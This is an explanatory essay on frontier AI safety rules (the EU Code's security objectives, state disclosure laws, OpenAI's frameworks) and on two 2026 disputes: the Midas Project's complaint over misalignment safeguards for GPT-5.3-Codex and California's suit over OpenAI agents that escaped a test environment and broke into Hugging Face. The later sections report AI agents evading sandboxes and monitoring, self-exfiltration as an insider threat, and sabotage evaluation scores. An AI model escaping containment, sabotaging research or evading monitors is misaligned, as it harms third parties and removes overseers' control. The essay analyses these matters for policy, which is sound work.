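A signatory must define risk tiers, including at least one that its model hasn't reached, and give a high-level description of the mitigations each tier would need. Anthropic made a similar promise in 2023, when it committed to defining ASL-4 one level early. The rule prevents a signatory from leaving the next level blank, but a "high-level" description could still be thin, and the signatory doesn't have to publish the full version.

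**Security safeguards.** The Code is much more precise about security. Each signatory must set a Security Goal that names the attackers it intends to stop. At a minimum, these must include insiders and "non-state external threats", which the Code defines as an operation comparable to:

- ten experienced cybersecurity professionals
- several months of work and a budget of up to €1 million
- major existing infrastructure for cyberattacks, but no existing access to the company

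The final Code doesn't require any of RAND's security levels. It mentions RAND's report only as an example of guidance that a signatory might compare its security with. But the attackers the Code covers resemble the crime syndicates and insiders that RAND's SL3 is meant to stop.

The broad definition of insiders includes senior researchers, managers, spies who have taken a job at the company, and AI models that try to copy themselves out of the company's systems. A Security Goal that excluded "sophisticated" insiders, as Anthropic's ASL-3 standard did from May 2025, would be hard to reconcile with that definition.

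To meet its goal, a signatory must achieve 25 listed objectives, each paired with at least one measure:

| Group | Objectives | Examples of the listed measures |
|---|---|---|
| General security | 4 | Multi-factor login, phishing filters, regular software updates |
| Unreleased weights | 6 | A register of every device that stores weights; encryption with at least 256-bit security |
| Access to the weights | 4 | Explicit approval of people and software, checked at least every six months |
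| Insider threats | 4 | Background checks; sandboxes that keep models from copying themselves out |
| Assurance | 7 | Attacks by testers, bug bounties, a team that responds to alerts |

A signatory may replace a measure with another that achieves the same objective, but must justify the change to the AI Office. For example, the Code specifies a particular kind of security chip for storing encryption keys, but a company could use a different device if it explained how that device prevents unauthorised access to the weights equally well. This largely avoids the problem of outdated measures, since the default is specific enough to audit and the objective still applies if the company departs from it.

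The Code also requires a company to protect weights until it publishes them for download or securely deletes them. This settles the question that SB 53 leaves open about "unreleased" weights.

The Code still leaves gaps, though. Some measures apply only "as appropriate". Signatories can phase measures in as capabilities grow, and they need outside security reviews only if their internal expertise is inadequate. A model is exempt if it is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. The Code calls for frequent red-teaming but doesn't require a signatory to show that a team with €1 million failed to steal the weights. An auditor could check the 25 measures and still be unsure whether together they would stop the attackers named in the goal.

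### What the AI Office sees

Signatories must give the AI Office unredacted access to their framework within five business days of approving it. By the time they put a model on the market, they must normally also submit a Model Report, which they can redact only if national security law requires it. It must describe:

- why the remaining risk is acceptable, what safety margin the company used, and what foreseeable conditions would undermine this reasoning
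- every safety mitigation, how it meets the Code's requirements, and its limitations
- the Security Goal, every security mitigation, and the reasons for any substitutes
- the risk with safeguards in place compared with the risk from the model at its full capability

The company must also include the relevant test results and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. An outsider would need roughly this much detail to judge the safeguards, but the public is entitled only to summaries. Signatories publish these only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk, and can remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

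The value of this arrangement depends on how well the AI Office uses the reports. The Commission couldn't investigate developers, order corrections or impose fines until 2 August 2026, a year after the obligations began (Soares, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, 2026). Fines can now reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). For a company with revenue of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million, several hundred times California's maximum for a single violation. In serious cases, the AI Office can also ask a developer to withdraw a model.

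The European Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues" with developers its first tool of choice, and said they would continue and perhaps intensify after August. These talks could produce a definite standard. The AI Office might tell a developer that a filter isn't "sufficiently robust" if testers can beat it in a day. But unless the office publishes its interpretation, outsiders and other developers won't know what it accepted.

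Staffing may limit the EU AI Office's scrutiny. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which the think tank Pour Demain found the office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose AI by 2030.

The table compares what the four regimes require.

| Regime | Minimum safeguard | Owed to the public | Owed to the regulator | Permitted redaction |
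|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, since January 2026 | None | How the developer "approaches" ten topics; a summary report for each new model | Summaries of internal-use risk; reports of critical incidents | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, legal duties; the developer must explain why |
| EU Code, enforceable through the AI Act since August 2026 | 25 security objectives with listed measures or equivalents; "appropriate" deployment safeguards | Summaries, where necessary to assess or reduce risk | Full framework and Model Report; serious incidents | For the regulator, almost none; for the public, sensitive security and commercial details |
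| New York, from January 2027 | None | How the developer "handles" the same topics, "in detail"; a summary report for each new model | Like California, plus anything later rules add | Same as California |
| Illinois, frameworks and audits from January 2028 | None | Like California, plus a redacted audit report | Like California, plus the redacted audit report | Same as California, but the auditor sees everything |

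### What OpenAI wrote for the law

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, from May 2026, is a good test of whether legal duties lead to more precise text. OpenAI designates this document as its framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of the framework that the EU's Code requires. It keeps its older Preparedness Framework for practices that may go beyond the law.

The legal document is less precise about deployment safeguards. It combines the Code's term "appropriate" with OpenAI's own "sufficiently minimize", and leaves out the Preparedness Framework's requirement to choose a test and an efficacy threshold for each safeguard.

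The Code clearly influenced OpenAI's section on security, which groups its measures under protecting unreleased weights, hardening access to them, insider threats and security assurance, four of the Code's five groups. But OpenAI leaves out the Code's numbers. The Code asks for encryption with at least 256-bit security and access checks at least every six months, while OpenAI mentions "encryption" and "regular review". OpenAI also doesn't name the attackers it intends to stop. It does mention ISO 27001 certification and SOC 2 Type II audits, which outsiders can verify more easily than most of its other measures.

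The two documents differ most on the most dangerous models. The new document defines Tier 3 for cyberattacks in almost the same way as the Preparedness Framework defines its Critical threshold, which Astra reached in September. But the new document omits the Preparedness Framework's instruction to halt development until OpenAI has specified safeguards. If only the designated framework is binding under SB 53, that law doesn't require OpenAI to follow the halt instruction.

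That isn't certain, because New York and Illinois define a frontier AI framework by its content, as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing catastrophic risks. The Preparedness Framework fits that description whatever OpenAI calls it. SB 53's ban on misleading statements also covers what OpenAI says about catastrophic risk in any document.

The comparison is also slightly unfair to OpenAI. It has to describe the mitigations needed at each risk tier in the version of its framework it gives the AI Office, and the Security Goal in its Model Reports. Those texts may be much more precise than the public summary, in which case the law would have produced better descriptions of safeguards, but ones that outsiders can't read.

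### Do disclosure laws reward vague promises?

A law that requires companies to keep their promises but doesn't require them to promise much seems to favour companies that promise little. Suppose one developer commits to fixing serious jailbreaks within 48 hours and takes 60 hours, while another commits to fixing them "promptly" and takes three weeks. The first has plainly broken SB 53, but the second can argue that three weeks was prompt for a difficult problem, even though its users were exposed for much longer.

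Precise text is also more work to maintain. If the first developer decides that 72 hours is more realistic, it may have to publish the change and justify it within 30 days, and critics will notice. The second developer can slow down without revising its framework because it promised only to act "promptly", so a company lawyer would have good reason to recommend that wording to both.

OpenAI's governance framework fits this argument but doesn't prove it. Frameworks were vague long before any of these laws applied, and several developers weakened theirs in 2025. A company may also write a legal document with little detail because it already has a more detailed one elsewhere. At least one case is evidence against the argument, since Anthropic moved its commitments on security audits into its compliance document, where they are probably easier to enforce.

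Defenders of disclosure laws can reply that a vague promise still carries some legal risk. If a company publicly calls its filters "robust" while its own tests show that beginners can beat them, a prosecutor could call the statement misleading, and the company would find it hard to use the good-faith exemption. The penalties are also small for companies of this size, so they may not influence drafting much, but this also gives companies less reason to comply.

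Another argument for disclosure laws is that legislators often know too little to write good safeguard requirements themselves, and published frameworks let them learn from what companies do. A vague duty that a court can enforce may also be worth more than a precise promise that a company can abandon whenever it likes. These are reasonable arguments for starting with disclosure, but weaker reasons to accept vague disclosure, because legislators and outsiders can't learn much from a framework that only says its safeguards will be "appropriate".

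The laws differ in how well they counter the incentive to write vaguely. California's law does little beyond banning misleading statements. New York's law requires detail, so the state could penalise a company directly for a vague framework if it enforces that requirement. Illinois's auditors could report that a promise is too vague to check, which would at least embarrass the company. The EU's security rules counter the incentive best, because every signatory has to specify which attackers it is defending against and account for the same 25 objectives.

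A legislature could extend that approach to deployment safeguards by requiring every developer to publish, for each capability threshold, which attackers its safeguards must withstand, for how long, and what test would show that they do. Developers would still choose their own safeguards and numbers, and some would probably set targets that are easy to meet. But "promptly" wouldn't satisfy the law, so a developer that wrote "48 hours" would no longer be at a legal disadvantage to one that was vaguer.

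## What happened when outsiders tried to hold OpenAI to its wording?

In 2026, outsiders challenged OpenAI over its safety commitments in two prominent cases. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleged in February that OpenAI had released a coding model without safeguards that its own framework required. In November, California sued the company, partly over what it had told the public about its safeguards. The first case depends on how to read one line of a table, and the second on whether OpenAI's assurances misled people.

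### The disputed line

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes the first model that the company treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI wasn't certain that the model had reached the threshold but couldn't rule it out, so it applied the High safeguards.

The Preparedness Framework lists those safeguards in a table. For a model that is High in cybersecurity, OpenAI commits to security controls and safeguards against misuse. It also requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment", which an appendix describes, "for large-scale internal deployment". A misaligned model acts against its developer's intentions, for example by sabotaging research or copying itself out of the company.

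The neighbouring column describes the risks that the safeguards address. OpenAI writes there that models able to get around sandboxes (isolated test environments) or monitoring "could compromise OpenAI's ability to track and mitigate all other risks". But the sentence begins "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", which OpenAI defines as the ability to carry out a long series of actions, enough to cause severe harm, without human direction.

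The Midas Project read the safeguard column literally and concluded that OpenAI needed the misalignment safeguards because GPT-5.3-Codex was High in cybersecurity. OpenAI also applies the condition in the risk column, so it reads the framework as requiring those safeguards only if a model is High in cybersecurity and has long-range autonomy.

### What the safeguards would have involved

As with misuse, OpenAI has to deal with every plausible known route to severe harm, in this case by establishing at least one of five claims:

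| Claim | Example safeguards | Example tests |
|---|---|---|
| The model can't act autonomously | None, since this depends on the model's abilities | Tests of long-range autonomy |
| Its values keep it from causing harm | Training, and methods for controlling deception | Red-teamers try to provoke harmful or deceptive behaviour |
| It follows instructions that rule out harm | Training on a detailed specification of how to behave | Large-scale use in realistic settings |
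| Oversight catches and stops harmful actions | AI monitors, human approval, logs that nobody can edit | Red-teamers build or imitate a hostile agent |
| The system gives it no way to cause harm | Sandboxes, limited internet access, few login credentials | Attempts to break the controls, including weaker versions of them |

These examples are only illustrative too, and the appendix doesn't set a detection rate for the monitors or specify how long a sandbox must withstand attack. So even if everyone had agreed that the duty applied, they could still have disagreed about whether OpenAI had met it.

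### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and could give the impression that any internal deployment of a High cyber model needed these safeguards. It said it had meant to require them only for models that also had long-range autonomy, and promised to make this more explicit in future versions of the framework.

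OpenAI thought GPT-5.3-Codex didn't need the safeguards because it had no evidence that the model had the necessary autonomy or was inclined to sabotage research or escape. But it acknowledged that it lacked robust tests and a threshold for long-range autonomy. It relied on proxies such as TerminalBench, a benchmark of tasks that a model performs by typing commands into a computer.

OpenAI was already monitoring its staff's use of Codex, but only after the fact. It wrote that this monitoring didn't prevent harm well enough to be adequate for a Safeguards Report on internal deployment, so OpenAI couldn't have relied on it alone if the duty had applied.

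OpenAI responded that it was confident it had complied with California's SB 53, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). A spokesperson added that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the results of the proxy tests.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. He thought OpenAI was blaming the wording to avoid admitting it hadn't followed its plan or updated it before the release. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It also argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rules before the release.

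### Does the text settle the dispute?

The text mostly supports the Midas Project's view that OpenAI had a duty. The safeguard column limits the requirement with one condition, "for large-scale internal deployment", so OpenAI could have added a condition about autonomy there but didn't.

The appendix is stronger evidence because it lists a lack of autonomy as one way to *meet* the standard, with a test of long-range autonomy as the suggested proof. If the standard applied only to models that had long-range autonomy, no model could meet it that way. OpenAI wrote the appendix for several kinds of risk, but cybersecurity is the only category whose High entry refers to it.

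OpenAI's best argument comes from the heading of the safeguard column, "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines". If a safeguard addresses a specific risk, and that risk arises only when a model has long-range autonomy, it makes some sense to skip the safeguard when the model lacks that autonomy. This makes OpenAI's reading possible, so Calvin goes slightly too far, but it is still the less natural reading.

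Another table in the framework does little to clarify the requirement. Its row on long-range autonomy lists as a "potential response" that OpenAI will require a "misalignment" safeguards report if a model is High or Critical in any category. Taken literally, this covers every High model, including those that OpenAI had treated as High in biology since ChatGPT agent in July 2025. But because the row is about long-range autonomy, it could instead cover only High or Critical models that also have long-range autonomy.

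Even on the Midas Project's reading, it's unclear from the framework's wording whether OpenAI broke its promise. OpenAI could have met the standard by showing that GPT-5.3-Codex wasn't autonomous enough to cause severe harm, which is close to what it argued afterwards. The dispute is then whether proxy tests and expert judgement were enough evidence, and the framework doesn't specify how strong the evidence has to be.

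The evidence in the system card was mixed:

- GPT-5.3-Codex completed 12 of 15 simulated attacks on computer networks, compared with 8 for its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI itself thought this suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy".
- The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model kept making progress on hard cyber tasks for tens of hours.
- Irregular, the security company, gave it a separate set of multi-stage attacks that require planning and recovery from errors. It solved none of them.
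- Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found low rates of deceptive behaviour but strong sabotage skills. It scored the model 0.88 out of 1 for sabotage, compared with 0.66 for GPT-5.2-Codex. Apollo noted that the gains might weaken safety arguments that depend mainly on a model's inability to do harm.

OpenAI also handled its uncertainty inconsistently. It treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cyber capability because it couldn't rule out that the model could automate a whole cyberattack on a reasonably well-defended target. Long-range autonomy includes nearly the same ability, carrying out a cyberattack without human direction, though it also covers tricking people where an attack requires it. Yet OpenAI treated doubt about the model's cyber ability as a reason to add safeguards, and didn't do the same with doubt about its autonomy.

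OpenAI's clarification also makes the requirement harder to check. OpenAI publishes which models it treats as High, so under the Midas Project's reading outsiders can see roughly when the duty begins, although "large-scale" is undefined. Under OpenAI's reading, the duty begins at a level of autonomy that OpenAI hasn't defined precisely and can't yet measure well.

### What came of the complaint

The California attorney general's office told Nolan it couldn't confirm or deny an investigation. No enforcement action over GPT-5.3-Codex appears to have become public by early December 2026, and OpenAI doesn't appear to have published the clearer version of its framework.

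Ambiguous wording might protect OpenAI if California did act. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, but they are also reluctant to punish someone for breaking an unclear rule. It isn't clear which approach a court would take if the state tried to fine a company for breaking a rule the company wrote itself. If it took the second, developers would benefit from their own bad drafting.

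The Midas Project made further allegations in September that depend less on interpretation. In *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, Forlini (2026) reported the group's claim that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times that year. OpenAI had promised in its Frontier Governance Framework to assess each new model for four kinds of risk, including loss of control, and to assign a risk tier from one to three for each kind. The system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra contained no such tiers.

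Anyone can check whether a system card contains a tier. OpenAI might have assigned the tiers privately, but then it may still have been required to publish them. In its reply to Forlini, OpenAI again said it was confident in its compliance and pointed to the older Preparedness Framework. That doesn't explain the missing tiers, and according to the Midas Project, the older framework has no assessment of loss of control that could replace them.

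### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC over a July incident in which hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents left a testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The suit relies on two laws that are older and broader than SB 53. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) explains that the Unfair Competition Law prohibits "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices", and that the public-nuisance law covers interference with rights that a community shares.

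Neither law sets a standard for AI safeguards, so California can argue that OpenAI deceived or endangered the public without proving that it broke a particular line of the Preparedness Framework. KQED reported in July that SB 53's duty to report incidents didn't cover the break-in, so that law would have been a poor fit for at least part of the complaint.

The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes these main allegations, which no court has yet tested:

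- OpenAI repeatedly assured the public that its safeguards included robust monitoring and secure test environments, and these statements were misleading.
- It failed to comply with its own internal policies.
- It continued testing despite evidence that its safeguards couldn't contain its models. In the weeks before the break-in, it "ignored or missed" signs that agents had already escaped.
- It learned of the break-in only when Hugging Face told it, days later.
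- It obstructed the attorney general's investigation by withholding details of other incidents.

According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that the complaint compares this with the 27 incidents OpenAI had disclosed publicly. Whether that gap is misleading depends partly on what counts as losing control and how serious the undisclosed incidents were.

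### How a vague assurance can mislead

Suppose a company promises "robust monitoring" of its AI agents, and its monitors catch 95% of staged attacks. Since "robust" has no cut-off, it would be hard to show that the company had broken its promise.

Now suppose the company knows that nobody reads the alerts at weekends. The promise is still imprecise, but most readers would have believed that someone was watching. A court considering whether the statement was misleading can compare what an ordinary reader would have understood with the facts. It doesn't need to define exactly how much monitoring counts as robust if the company's monitoring clearly fell short.

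The alleged delay in detecting the Hugging Face break-in might be a clear case. If OpenAI's agents attacked another company for two and a half days and OpenAI found out from the victim, many people would say its monitoring wasn't robust in any ordinary sense of the word. OpenAI could reply that one failure doesn't prove the whole monitoring system was weak, or that its statements were about other systems.

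The claim about secure test environments is probably easier to attack because it's closer to a statement of fact. In August, the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) published a letter on behalf of several states, complaining that OpenAI hadn't confirmed that its "secure and isolated" test environment was in fact secure or isolated. Still, a company can honestly call a system secure and then discover an unknown flaw, so it matters whether OpenAI "ignored" earlier warning signs or "missed" them. If it ignored them, it may have kept reassuring people after it had reason to doubt its own statements, whereas missing them would support the claim that its monitoring was poor but be weaker evidence that it knowingly misled anyone.

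A company can also defend a vague assurance by arguing that it was too vague to mislead. US courts often treat general boasts, such as "the best coffee in town", as puffery that no reasonable customer relies on. "Robust" might count as puffery in an advertisement, but it's less likely to in a safety document, which a company publishes so that people will rely on it. The exact statements and where OpenAI made them will therefore matter a lot. The complaint's introduction summarises OpenAI's assurances as "robust monitoring" without quoting the original.

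The allegation about internal policies could avoid some of these problems, because a private manual might contain a definite rule, such as a deadline for investigating alerts, that a court could compare with OpenAI's logs. But the California Attorney General's Office doesn't identify the policies when it makes this allegation, so outsiders can't yet tell whether they are more precise than the public framework.

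### Was the February dispute a warning?

The two cases concern related safeguards. In February, OpenAI said it didn't have to meet its misalignment standard, which includes sandboxes, limits on internet access, and monitors that stop harmful actions. The standard also suggests testing whether models can break weaker versions of the company's controls. Five months later, OpenAI's controls failed to contain its agents.

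This doesn't show that the Midas Project was right about GPT-5.3-Codex. KQED reports that the models in the July incident included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, which may have had autonomy that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked. It's also unclear whether running hundreds of agents in a cybersecurity test counts as "large-scale internal deployment". An engineer might reasonably think the phrase covers only everyday use by staff. If so, the requirement wouldn't have applied to the July test under either side's reading.

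But the incident does make OpenAI's narrower reading look less wise as a policy. OpenAI chose to wait for evidence of long-range autonomy before requiring these safeguards, at a time when it couldn't measure that ability well, so a model could have gained that ability before OpenAI noticed.

### OpenAI's response and the state of the case

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said California's lawsuit seemed to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since the break-in, its stronger safeguards, and a framework for identifying when agents depart from their instructions. He also said OpenAI would keep working constructively with the attorney general.

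This is a fair response to the suggestion that OpenAI is uniquely careless, and OpenAI has disclosed more about such incidents than most of its competitors. It's a weaker response to the deception claim, because if OpenAI's earlier statements were misleading, neither later reports nor other companies' problems with their models would make them accurate.

No court appears to have ruled on the suit by early December, less than three weeks after California filed it. California is asking for orders that OpenAI stop the alleged practices and remove the alleged danger to the public. It also wants restitution, any profits from the practices, and $2,500 from each defendant for every violation of the Unfair Competition Law.

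The size of any penalty would depend heavily on how the court counted violations. The two defendants would owe a total of $100,000, which is trivial for OpenAI, if the court counted 20 misleading statements, but $5 billion if it counted a million misled users.

The court orders could matter more than the penalties, but vague wording could make them hard to enforce. If a court ordered OpenAI to use "adequate" safeguards, California and OpenAI could end up disputing that word, like the two experts the judges imagined in the LabMD case. The court could more easily enforce an order that no test environment for hacking agents may have any route to the internet, or that a person must review every serious alert within an hour. California may only have to show that OpenAI's monitoring was clearly not robust to win the case, but it will have to specify what OpenAI must do instead if it wants a useful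 order.
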